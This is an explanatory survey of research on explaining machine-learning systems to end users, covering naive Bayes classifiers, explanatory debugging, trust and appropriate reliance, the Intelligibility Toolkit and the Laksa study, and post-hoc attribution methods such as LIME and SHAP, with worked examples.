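# Explaining and debugging machine-learning systems for end users, and whether explanations let users judge trustworthiness

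## End users, learned assistants and the problem of deciding when to trust them

Research on explaining and debugging machine learning for end users is a branch of human–computer interaction. End users are people who use a machine-learning system but did not build it and have no training in machine learning. They have to decide when to rely on the system and what to do when it makes a mistake, and since about 2010 researchers have built tools to help them with both. These systems are called assistants here, meaning systems with learned behaviour that do work for a user. Early assistants sorted email, and those of 2026 include language models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

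*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an email program, built for an experiment, that files each new message under hockey or baseball and sometimes picks the wrong folder. The part that picks the folder is a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, which here are messages already in the right folder. The program started with only five such messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted messages. The properties of a message that the classifier uses are called its features, and in this program they are words.

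The sorter's method is naive Bayes, one of the simplest in machine learning. For each folder it computes a score:

score = share of training messages in the folder × probability of word 1 in that folder × probability of word 2 in that folder × …

The probability of a word in a folder is roughly its count in the folder's training messages divided by the total number of words in them. The program adds a small number, usually 1, to every word's count, because otherwise a word that never appeared in the hockey folder would multiply the hockey score by zero. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, as if "Stanley" and "Cup" had no tendency to appear together.

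Suppose that 60% of the training messages are about hockey and 40% are about baseball. A new message contains two words that the classifier uses, "Canadian" and "pitcher". "Canadian" has a probability of 0.02 in the hockey folder and 0.01 in the baseball folder, and "pitcher" has 0.001 and 0.01. Hockey scores 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000012, and baseball scores 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000040. Dividing each score by their sum gives 23% for hockey and 77% for baseball, so the classifier labels the message as baseball. The 77% is the classifier's confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that its output is correct. If the message was about a hockey goalkeeper who throws like a pitcher, the label is wrong even though the confidence is 77%.

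Mistakes like this can occur even when the learning algorithm has no bugs. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) lists the usual causes: errors in the training data, too little training data, a method too simple to capture the distinction, or training examples that differ from the inputs the system later receives.

A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also gets its behaviour from training data, but it differs from the sorter in many other ways. It is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers train first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and then to be useful. It produces open-ended text, whereas the sorter chooses between two labels. Its features are patterns of activity inside the network, which specialists can decode only in part, so a user has no short list of words and weights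 to read. Its confidence is also harder to interpret, because the probability that the network gives to the next piece of text is not the probability that the finished answer is true. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its own answer whenever a user asks for one.

### Why the checking falls to the user

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, asked who can fix a mistake made by a program that has learned from one person's behaviour. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot repair every user's copy, since each has learned something different. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, described how an assistant changes after it leaves the specialist. The specialist writes the algorithm, then trains and tests a first version of the assistant. Once on the user's computer, the assistant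 sorts messages and collects new training data from what the user does. Each round of learning in effect generates a new program, which can label the same message differently from one week to the next, and the specialist is no longer there to test it.

The second reason applies even if the assistant never changes, because the right folder is whichever one the user wants. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues' 2015 paper, an engineer named Alice wants her program to sort messages from her colleague Bob by topic. Messages about hockey should go with the office sports pool, messages about their joint work with the project, and the rest in a folder of Bob's own. No test that a software company runs before release can cover these preferences. The same reason applies to language-model assistants, including those that aren't trained further on a particular user's data. Their makers test them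 extensively, but only the user can judge whether a meeting summary kept the points that mattered to her.

The only person in a position to check a system's output may still be bad at checking it. Alice is the authority on her own folders, but not on subjects such as the fair price of a used car. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars whether the prices in a series of listings were reasonable, and gave them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those. Their overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed.

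How much this matters depends on the task. Kulesza and colleagues' 2011 paper put the accuracy of a good assistant of the time at 80–90%, which is tolerable for sorting sports email. The paper was concerned with assistants that categorise research transcripts or monitor the safety of an elderly parent, where an unnoticed mistake can have serious consequences.

### Explaining, correcting and testing

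Around 2010, researchers began to offer end users three kinds of help. The first is explaining an output. Brian Lim and Anind Dey built a toolkit that let programmers add explanations to applications based on common kinds of model. The second is letting the user correct the model. In explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2010, the system explains its prediction and the user corrects the system by changing that explanation. Alice would see the words that count towards "sports", add some she knows are relevant and remove others, much as users of the 2015 sorter, EluciDebug, could. The third is test selection, or choosing the few outputs a user should check to find the most mistakes.

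An explanation usually concerns an output that the user is already looking at, so it is little help in finding a misfiled message among a thousand. Testing finds mistakes and can confirm that a repair has worked, but it does not fix them. The 2011 paper therefore presented its testing method as a complement to explanation and debugging.

Explanations and corrections both depend on the user's mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that lets the user predict what it will do. A user who thinks the message sorter goes only by the sender will be baffled when two messages from Bob land in different folders. Knowing that it multiplies word probabilities, the user can guess which messages it will misfile and which correction will help.

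An explanation can describe how a model reached its answer, or it can argue that the answer is right. EluciDebug's explanations are of the first kind. It displays "pitcher" in large type because the word is much more likely to appear in baseball messages, which shows the user numbers that went into the prediction. How accurately such an explanation describes the model's computation is called its faithfulness, or soundness in the explanatory-debugging literature. An explanation of the second kind need not describe how the model reached its answer. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues used this kind, having GPT-5.1 return a verdict on each price with a short argument for it based on the photographs, the specifications or both.

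Neither sort of explanation establishes that the answer is correct. When a system misfiles a message, a perfectly faithful explanation shows how it made the mistake, but this helps only if the user notices something wrong, such as the weight on "pitcher" in a joke about hockey. An argument can help when the user can check its premises, for instance by comparing a remark about high mileage with the listing. A user who cannot check them cannot tell whether a good argument supports a right answer or a wrong one.

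### Trust, reliance and discrimination

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or using the output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to engage it, and a person under pressure may use a system they distrust. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire showing that users trust an assistant more does not show what they do with its answers.

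Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs, as operators in some paper mills did when they refused to use automated controllers. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

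Deciding when to trust an assistant takes discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, which a general level of trust can't provide. Lee and See similarly distinguish calibration, how well trust matches a system's capability, from resolution, how finely trust follows differences in that capability. A user who knows that a message sorter is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust but still doesn't know which messages to check.

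Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 85% of each.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| All answers accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 80% |

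Underreliance has fallen and overreliance has grown. The user is more willing to depend on the assistant, so trust has presumably risen, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accepted answer is still exactly as likely to be right as one drawn at random from the hundred.

If a share *p* of the answers is right, and the user accepts a fraction *a* of the right ones and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*. Raising *a* and *b* in the same proportion doesn't change these odds. An explanation that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones has to raise *a*/*b*. If 80 of 100 answers were right, and an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 85% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 30%, the user would accept 68 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers would be right.

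Counting correct final decisions can hide the difference. If each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one, so the user in the table makes 56 + 6 = 62 correct decisions without explanations and 68 + 3 = 71 with them. This gain comes entirely from agreeing more often with an assistant that is usually right, not from better judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against confusing the two when they separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same separation formally by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation and separately measuring the loss from failing to tell cases apart. The gain in the example is real, but accepting every answer unread would have given 80 correct decisions. The gain also depends on the assistant usually being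 right. If only 40 of its hundred answers were right, the same rise in acceptance would cut correct decisions from 46 to 43.

The used-car experiment closely fit this pattern. GPT-5.1's advice was right on 75% of the listings, by design. Participants who saw only an overall verdict accepted it in 64.9% of cases. Those who also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation, accepted the overall verdict in 74.1% of cases. In both groups about 78% of the accepted verdicts were right, so participants were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and the richer display did not improve that ability. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still short of the 75% that accepting every verdict would have produced. Explanations alone also raised the number of correct decisions, but Mishra and colleagues caution against reading that as evidence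 of discrimination, since the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. However, wrong advice made up only a quarter of the cases, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect there.

Many experiments don't report enough to apply this test. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. The most common measure was final accuracy, used in 16 studies. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system, which combines acceptance of right and wrong advice. Acceptance is also ambiguous because a user who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. When the first answer conflicts with the advice, researchers can count how often people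 switch to right advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies this procedure to language models and divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This ratio is *a*/*b* restricted to cases of initial disagreement, and a value of 1 means people switch to right and wrong advice equally often. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because people outside the laboratory often consult an assistant without first forming their own answer, and because a first guess can anchor the second.

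## Generating explanations from simple models: the Intelligibility Toolkit

The Intelligibility Toolkit is a software library that generates explanations from the decision model inside an application, so programmers don't have to write each one by hand. Brian Lim and Anind Dey, then at Carnegie Mellon University, presented it in *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2010). A context-aware application reads sensors and adapts its behaviour to what they detect, usually without asking the user. For example, a phone might infer whether its owner is free to take a call. The owner didn't enter the sensor readings and may not know the phone took any, so a wrong result can be baffling.

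Lim and Dey surveyed 114 context-aware applications to find which kinds of decision model programmers used, and built the toolkit for four kinds: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes and hidden Markov models. All four are simple enough for a program to generate an explanation directly from the model's conditions or probabilities. The explanations are therefore faithful to the model, at least before the toolkit shortens them.

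*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, a phone application that uses the toolkit. Laksa shows friends, relatives and coworkers whether its user is free. Hand-written rules set the user's status to Available, Semi-Available or Unavailable based on six factors: the user's place, motion and schedule, the sound around the phone, the ringer setting and who is asking. Laksa infers some of these factors, using a decision tree to recognise motion from the phone's accelerometer and a naive Bayes classifier to recognise sound from the microphone.

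### Eight types of question

The toolkit answers eight types of question. The answers in the table are for an example in which a coworker checks the status of a Laksa user who is talking in her office. One rule makes her unavailable when she is in her office and the phone detects talking. Another makes her semi-available when she is in a library. Otherwise, she is available.

| Question | Content of the answer | Example |
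|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current values of the factors | The place is Office and the sound is Talking |
| What | Current output | Unavailable |
| Outputs | All possible outputs | Available, Semi-Available, Unavailable |
| Certainty | The model's confidence | 80% that the sound is talking |
| Why | Conditions or evidence behind the output | The place is Office and the sound is Talking |
| Why Not | What ruled out another output | Not Semi-Available, because the place is not Library |
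| How To | General conditions for an output | Semi-Available whenever the place is Library |
| What If | Output for values that the user sets | With music instead of talking, Available |

Four components produce an answer. The Querier takes the user's question and passes it to an Explainer, which contains the algorithm for one type of model and stores its answer in a standard form. The Reducer shortens the answer, and the Presenter turns it into text or a picture. Because the form is standard, a programmer can redesign the display without changing the algorithm. In Laksa, a user who asks why her place is Office sees a map on which a circle around her estimated position overlaps a circle around the office. For sound, she sees a bar chart.

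The programmer has to choose words that users will understand, because the toolkit cannot do this. For the features in Laksa's sound classifier, Lim and Dey changed the engineering terms "spectral entropy" to "pitch pureness" and "low-energy frame rate" to "periods of silence".

### Reading explanations off rules and trees

For a model made of rules, the toolkit writes the route to each output as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold. Suppose that Laksa's office rule has a companion, which makes the user unavailable when her schedule shows work and her ringer is silent:

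Unavailable if (place = Office **and** sound = Talking) **or** (schedule = Work **and** ringer = Silent)

The whole expression answers How To. To answer Why, the Explainer picks the alternative whose conditions all currently hold. To answer Why Not, it lists the conditions that fail in each alternative. If the user is in her office with music playing, an empty schedule and the ringer on, the first alternative fails on one condition and the second on two. The Reducer can keep the shorter explanation of why she isn't classified as unavailable, which is that the phone detects no talking.

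A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the phone is tilted beyond a certain angle, and each branch ends in an output. Each path through the tree is a set of conditions that must all hold, and paths that end in the same output are alternatives. A tree therefore has the same form as a set of rules, so the toolkit uses the same procedure to answer users' questions. When a Laksa user asks why the phone did not recognise cycling, the answer lists the conditions that failed, for example that the phone was tilted too far or the movement was not vigorous enough.

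Explaining a default output takes more work. When Lim and Dey tested Laksa, they gave it six rules for Unavailable and Semi-Available and treated every other case as Available. A user is therefore available when at least one condition in each of the six rules is false. To list the alternative reasons for this, a program has to pick one failed condition from every rule. Six rules with two conditions each would give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, before the program removes duplicates and contradictions, and every condition in those combinations would be negative. Laksa's explanations were much shorter, with at most nine reasons for a status, but participants still found them long, and one complained of the "excessive use of negatives" in the Why Not answers.

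### Weights of evidence

In a naive Bayes classifier, every feature makes an output somewhat more or less probable, and there are no conditions that hold or fail. The explanation therefore has to show how much each feature changes the probability. The toolkit does this with weights of evidence, which come from rearranging the naive Bayes formula.

Laksa's sound classifier computes its scores as the email sorter did, starting from each output's share of the training data, or prior probability. Dividing the score for talking by the score for music gives the odds of talking, where P(feature 1 | talking) is the probability of feature 1 in recordings of talking:

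odds = P(talking)/P(music) × P(feature 1 | talking)/P(feature 1 | music) × P(feature 2 | talking)/P(feature 2 | music) × …

Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds) = ln[P(talking)/P(music)] + ln[P(feature 1 | talking)/P(feature 1 | music)] + ln[P(feature 2 | talking)/P(feature 2 | music)] + …

Each term after the first is the weight of evidence from one feature. A positive weight counts towards talking, a negative weight counts towards music, and a weight of zero means the feature is equally likely in both.

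Suppose 40% of the training recordings are talking and 60% are music. A new recording has frequent silences, which occur in 80% of talking and 20% of music. It also has a steady pitch, which occurs in 30% of talking and 50% of music.

| | Talking | Music | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| Frequent silences | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | +1.386 |
| Steady pitch | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.511 |
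| Total | | | 1.6 | +0.470 |

The odds of talking are e^0.470 = 1.6, so the probability is 1.6/(1.6 + 1) = 62%. A bar chart of the weights shows that the silences outweighed both the steady pitch and music being more common to begin with.

When a classifier has more than two outputs, Why and Why Not explanations make different comparisons. In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) say that a Why explanation contrasts the chosen output with all the others, while a Why Not explanation contrasts it with the one the user expected. The Why Not explanation is often more useful, because people tend to ask for an explanation when they expected something else.

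Weights of evidence are a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one output. They answer How To questions poorly. In the example, the bar for silences shows a weight of +1.386, but not what would happen if the recording had few silences. The classifier would then use probabilities of 0.2 for talking and 0.8 for music, and the weight would become −1.386. The total would fall to −2.303 and the probability of talking to 9%. A user can find this out by asking What If, which runs the model again on the new values. Lim and colleagues knew of no feature-attribution method that let users predict and control a system, and considered this a large research gap given how popular such methods had become.

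The weights add up exactly to the classifier's log odds, but its confidence can still be misplaced. If a second feature measured the same silences slightly differently, the "naive" classifier would add 1.386 again, and its confidence in talking would rise from 62% to 86% with no new information. The bar chart would show the repeated evidence as two separate, strong pieces of evidence.

A hidden Markov model extends this approach to events over time. It infers a series of hidden states, such as a person's activities at home during a morning, from a series of sensor readings. Like naive Bayes, it uses the probability of each reading during each activity, but it also uses the probability that one activity follows another. An explanation therefore has to include evidence from earlier moments. For example, the model may infer washing up partly because it inferred cooking just before, even if the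 current readings fit another activity equally well.

### What users wanted to know

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied test users of CALO, an assistant that adapted to its user. They identified eight themes that affected trust and concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns. They inferred this from the concerns and did not compare users with and without explanations.

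*Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009) looks more closely at which information people want, using two experiments built on scenarios from four real applications. In the first, participants described what they would want to know in each situation. In the second, Lim and Dey offered them specific types of information and checked whether it would satisfy them. Participants asked a wider range of questions than earlier context-aware applications could answer, since those typically covered only Inputs, What, Why and Why Not. Lim and Dey gave the toolkit a longer list of questions in response to this finding.

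People may ask far fewer questions in ordinary use than in a survey, where a scenario prompts them to think of some. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied everyday, low-stakes systems. They interviewed 21 people, most of whom felt that viewing an explanation wouldn't be worth the effort. They then asked 14 people to keep diaries for two weeks, and only 7% of the entries recorded wanting an explanation.

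Similarly, only 1.23% of the risks that users reported with language-model chatbots in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) concerned explanation or interpretability. Some users preferred a summary to the full reasoning, and explanations often mattered only when the stakes were high and users had to verify an answer. Neither percentage measures how useful an explanation is when someone needs one, but both suggest that an assistant should show most of its explanations only when the user asks.

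Users who want an explanation may not know what to ask. One person who tried Laksa said it offered too many questions and she didn't necessarily know which would serve her purpose. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that lets people question an automatically generated plan in ordinary language. But lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the designers added a component that suggests some. The system still translates each request into a fixed type of question. For example, it treats "How can I find time to cook dinner?" as a How question about the goal of cooking, and answers by naming another goal that the user would have to drop.

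A language model can also answer questions without limiting users to a fixed list of question types. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) discusses robots whose language model looks up relevant records in the robot's logs and summarises them for the user. This approach handles a much wider range of questions than the toolkit, but its answers can cover only what the robot recorded, whereas the toolkit computes each answer from the model that made the decision.

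### What users learned from the answers

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared types of automatically generated explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation, then took a test of how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Participants who received "Why Not" explanations understood less than those who received "Why" explanations, though they performed adequately. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can improve a user's mental model, but not that it leads users to rely on the system appropriately.

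The 2010 toolkit paper did not test users' trust either. Lim and Dey validated the toolkit by using it to build three demonstration applications, which showed that it could generate explanations for working programs.

The Laksa study came closer to ordinary use. Lim and Dey recruited 13 people, 12 of whom continued beyond the training scenario, and followed them around a university campus for about two and a half hours each. Participants looked for a book in a library, rode a stationary bicycle and thought aloud as they used Laksa to work out what had happened. The sensor data was recorded earlier, which let the researchers introduce mistakes deliberately. Participants used explanations most when Laksa behaved unexpectedly.

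In one scenario, Laksa reported that a friend was available and listening to music when the friend was in a meeting. One participant accepted the report because Laksa's confidence in music was 93%, and was confused when it turned out to be wrong. Another looked at the weights of evidence and became uncertain about the report because one feature, pitch fluctuation, counted strongly towards talking while all the others counted towards music. The detailed explanation gave her a reason for doubt that the single percentage did not show, but one participant's hesitation is very weak evidence that it would help people in general.

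Users also drew different conclusions from the same confidence scores. In a scenario about whether to contact a friend, Laksa showed 73% confidence that the friend was listening to music. One participant considered anything above 50% "good enough", while another noticed the 8% probability that the friend was talking and became reluctant to call. In controlled tests of a location-aware and a sound-aware application, explanations helped when the application was highly certain, but were harmful when it behaved appropriately and displayed low certainty.

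Several participants misread correct explanations. One was at the library and asked when her status would be Semi-Available. The answer listed "Place = Library" as a condition, and she took this to mean that Laksa had located her correctly, but it had placed her in an office. Another saw that his friend was at the office and decided that the friend must be unavailable, overlooking the second condition, that the friend also had to be talking. He kept looking for clues to support this belief and needed the experimenter's help to find the fault. A better algorithm would not have prevented either mistake, because the explanations already contained the right conditions.

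Explanations also changed how participants assigned blame. When a loud call interrupted them in the library, they learned that Laksa had confused the library with a nearby office. Three participants forgave the mistake because they understood how hard it was to sense location there. Two became harsher because they wrongly expected indoor positioning to be as precise as GPS. They had all seen the same fault and explanation, so the difference came from their existing beliefs about the technology.

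### Shortened explanations and larger models

Laksa's users wanted less detail than the toolkit could provide. Most paid attention to one to three features of motion or sound, and one suggested showing at most three or four reasons. Explanations therefore need to be shortened, but this leaves out part of what the model used. In the worked example, a display that kept only the largest weight would show +1.386 in favour of talking. That weight alone corresponds to odds of 4, or a probability of 80%, while the classifier's confidence was 62%. The explanation would still be accurate about the silences, but it would lose completeness, which is how much of the basis for a prediction an explanation covers.

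The bar chart for the mistaken music report had the same problem. Laksa combined the weights of the sound features that were hardest to describe in ordinary words into one bar labelled as hidden features. That bar was among the strongest evidence for music. A user who wanted to know why Laksa was so sure could see that hidden features had counted heavily towards the wrong answer, but not what those features were.

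The toolkit also does not cover ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. A random forest, for example, takes a vote among decision trees trained on different samples of the data. Each tree alone is easy to explain, but the vote depends on the path an input takes through every tree. A hundred trees with ten paths each allow up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of paths, too many to list even though many of them contradict each other. Lim and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the toolkit did not generate explanations for recent models, though they thought its data structures could hold newer kinds of rules and feature attributions. By then, methods such as LIME and SHAP could estimate feature attributions for almost any type of model.

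## Toolkits that explain any model: LIME, SHAP and the limits of feature attribution

The Intelligibility Toolkit derived its explanations from a model's own rules and probabilities, so it needed a separate algorithm for each type of model. Large ensembles and neural networks are harder to interpret this way. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that explaining a complex model requires a simpler approximation of it, which they call an explanation model.

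Some of the most popular methods build the explanation model using only the original model's inputs and outputs. A program changes the input, runs the original model again and records how the output changes. The same program can therefore explain an email sorter, an image classifier or a type of model not yet invented. It also works on a model whose owner keeps the details secret, as long as people can submit inputs and see the outputs.

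The drawback is that these explanations are estimates. The toolkit's weights of evidence were the exact terms the classifier added up, whereas an explanation model can differ from the model it approximates. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc because a separate method produces them after the output.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME relies on most curves being nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, may describe it well for inputs close to the one the user is looking at.

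Suppose a neural network gives a message a 0.9 probability of being about baseball, and two words in the message matter, "pitcher" and "inning". LIME explains the prediction in five steps:

1. It describes the message in terms a person can understand, here as a list of words that are present or absent. For a photograph, it uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The network itself may use quite different features.
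2. It makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the network on each copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the results, so that close copies count most. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

With two words there are only four possible copies:

| Words kept | Network's probability of baseball | Closeness weight |
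|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1 |
| "pitcher" only | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "inning" only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.433 and adds 0.28 if "pitcher" is present and 0.18 if "inning" is present. It predicts 0.893 for the full message, close to the network's 0.9. It is least accurate for the copy with neither word, predicting 0.433 compared with the network's 0.5, because that copy had the lowest weight.

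In general, LIME looks for the explanation model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The first part measures unfaithfulness, as the squared gap between the two models weighted by closeness π(z). Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than a chosen number of words, K. Trying every possible set of K words would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model using only those words. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining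 one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for each prediction and were simple enough for the researchers to see which ones. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but the test had to use models that people can largely interpret without LIME, because nobody has a list of the features that matter to a complex network.

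LIME can also fail in ways that its developers acknowledged. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. LIME's linear model may approximate the original model poorly, even close to the input. LIME can measure how well the two models agree on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing this figure to the user.

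One explained prediction is a poor guide to a whole model, and users won't read hundreds of explanations. A companion method, SP-LIME, therefore picks a small set of examples to show. It scores each feature's importance based on the explanations the feature appears in, then repeatedly adds the example whose explanation covers the most important features not yet shown, which avoids repetition.

### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

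Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, takes its formula from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. In SHAP, the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and the output expected when no feature values are known.

In the baseball example, the payoff is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. How much of it belongs to "pitcher" depends on which word comes first. Adding "pitcher" to a message with neither word raises the probability by 0.2, but adding it after "inning" raises it by 0.3. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

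| Order | Added by "pitcher" | Added by "inning" |
|---|---|---|
| "pitcher", then "inning" | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| "inning", then "pitcher" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two words together add 0.1 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the averaging splits this 0.1 equally between them.

With M features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

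where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the output when the model has only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, it is one half for both the empty set and the set containing the other word.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for this formula is that no other additive attribution has all of the following properties:

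- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input receives zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's coefficients need not be locally accurate, and in the example they added up to 0.893, not 0.9.

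Calculating Shapley values exactly is usually impractical, because 30 features have over a billion combinations. Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but replaces the closeness weights with ones that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. These weights are infinite for the full input and the empty one, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly at both. LIME gave "pitcher" 0.28 and SHAP gives it 0.25. Both used the same four outputs from the same network, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

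SHAP also needs a way to represent a missing feature. A word can be deleted from a text, but a loan model can't run without a figure for income, so SHAP fills in incomes from other applicants, called background data, and averages the results. The usual shortcut draws these values as if features were independent. It can therefore create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's predictions for them.

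### What the main packages offer

Programmers rarely write these methods themselves. They use free software packages, which differ in what they generate and in how much control over the model they require.

| Package | What it generates | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Attributions for single outputs, and rankings of features over many outputs | Data scientists with an existing model |
| InterpretML | Models that are readable from the start, with a curve for each feature | Data scientists who can choose the model |
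| AI Explainability 360 | Rules, similar past cases and contrasts with other outcomes | Developers building displays for several audiences |
| Captum | Attributions for neural networks written in PyTorch, a popular programming framework | Neural-network developers |
| Alibi | Attributions, counterfactuals and "anchors", which are conditions sufficient to keep an output the same | Developers |
| What-If Tool | Outputs for edited inputs, and the nearest counterfactual | Practitioners exploring a model without writing much code |
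| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals for one output | Developers |

SHAP is under active development. Version 0.52.0, released on May 28, 2026, rewrote much of its lower-level code (SHAP *Release notes*, 2026).

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ to change the output, for example "the bank would have approved this loan if your income were $5,000 higher". It resembles the Intelligibility Toolkit's How To answer, but describes one change for one person instead of listing general conditions. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, suggest that a rejected applicant may prefer this kind of explanation because they can act on it, while a data scientist debugging the model may find it less useful. They therefore recommend finding out who needs an explanation, and why, before choosing a method.

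InterpretML's readable models need no post-hoc explanation. They are generalised additive models, which calculate a separate curve for each feature and add the results. A curve can take almost any shape, so the model can learn that income rises with age and then falls, and a user can see this on a chart. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point to considerable evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in healthcare and criminal justice. Additive models are much less useful for photographs or free text, where a single pixel or word means little without its context.

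Almost all of these packages are for people who write code. An end user sees an attribution only if a developer builds a display for it, and the packages' usual charts make sense only to readers who know what the numbers mean.

### Unstable attributions and the choice of baseline

LIME tests a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. In the baseball example, suppose one run missed the copy with neither word. The linear model would fit the other three copies exactly and give "pitcher" 0.3 and "inning" 0.2. A run that missed the copy with only "inning" would give both words 0.2, and the user would conclude that they mattered equally. A real run would test all four copies, but a message with 30 different words has over a billion, and LIME might test 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because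 copies far from the original get little weight, and a larger sample reduces the noise further. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach mention a different kind of instability, in which similar inputs with similar predictions receive dissimilar explanations. More sampling would not remove it if the model itself behaves differently around the two inputs.

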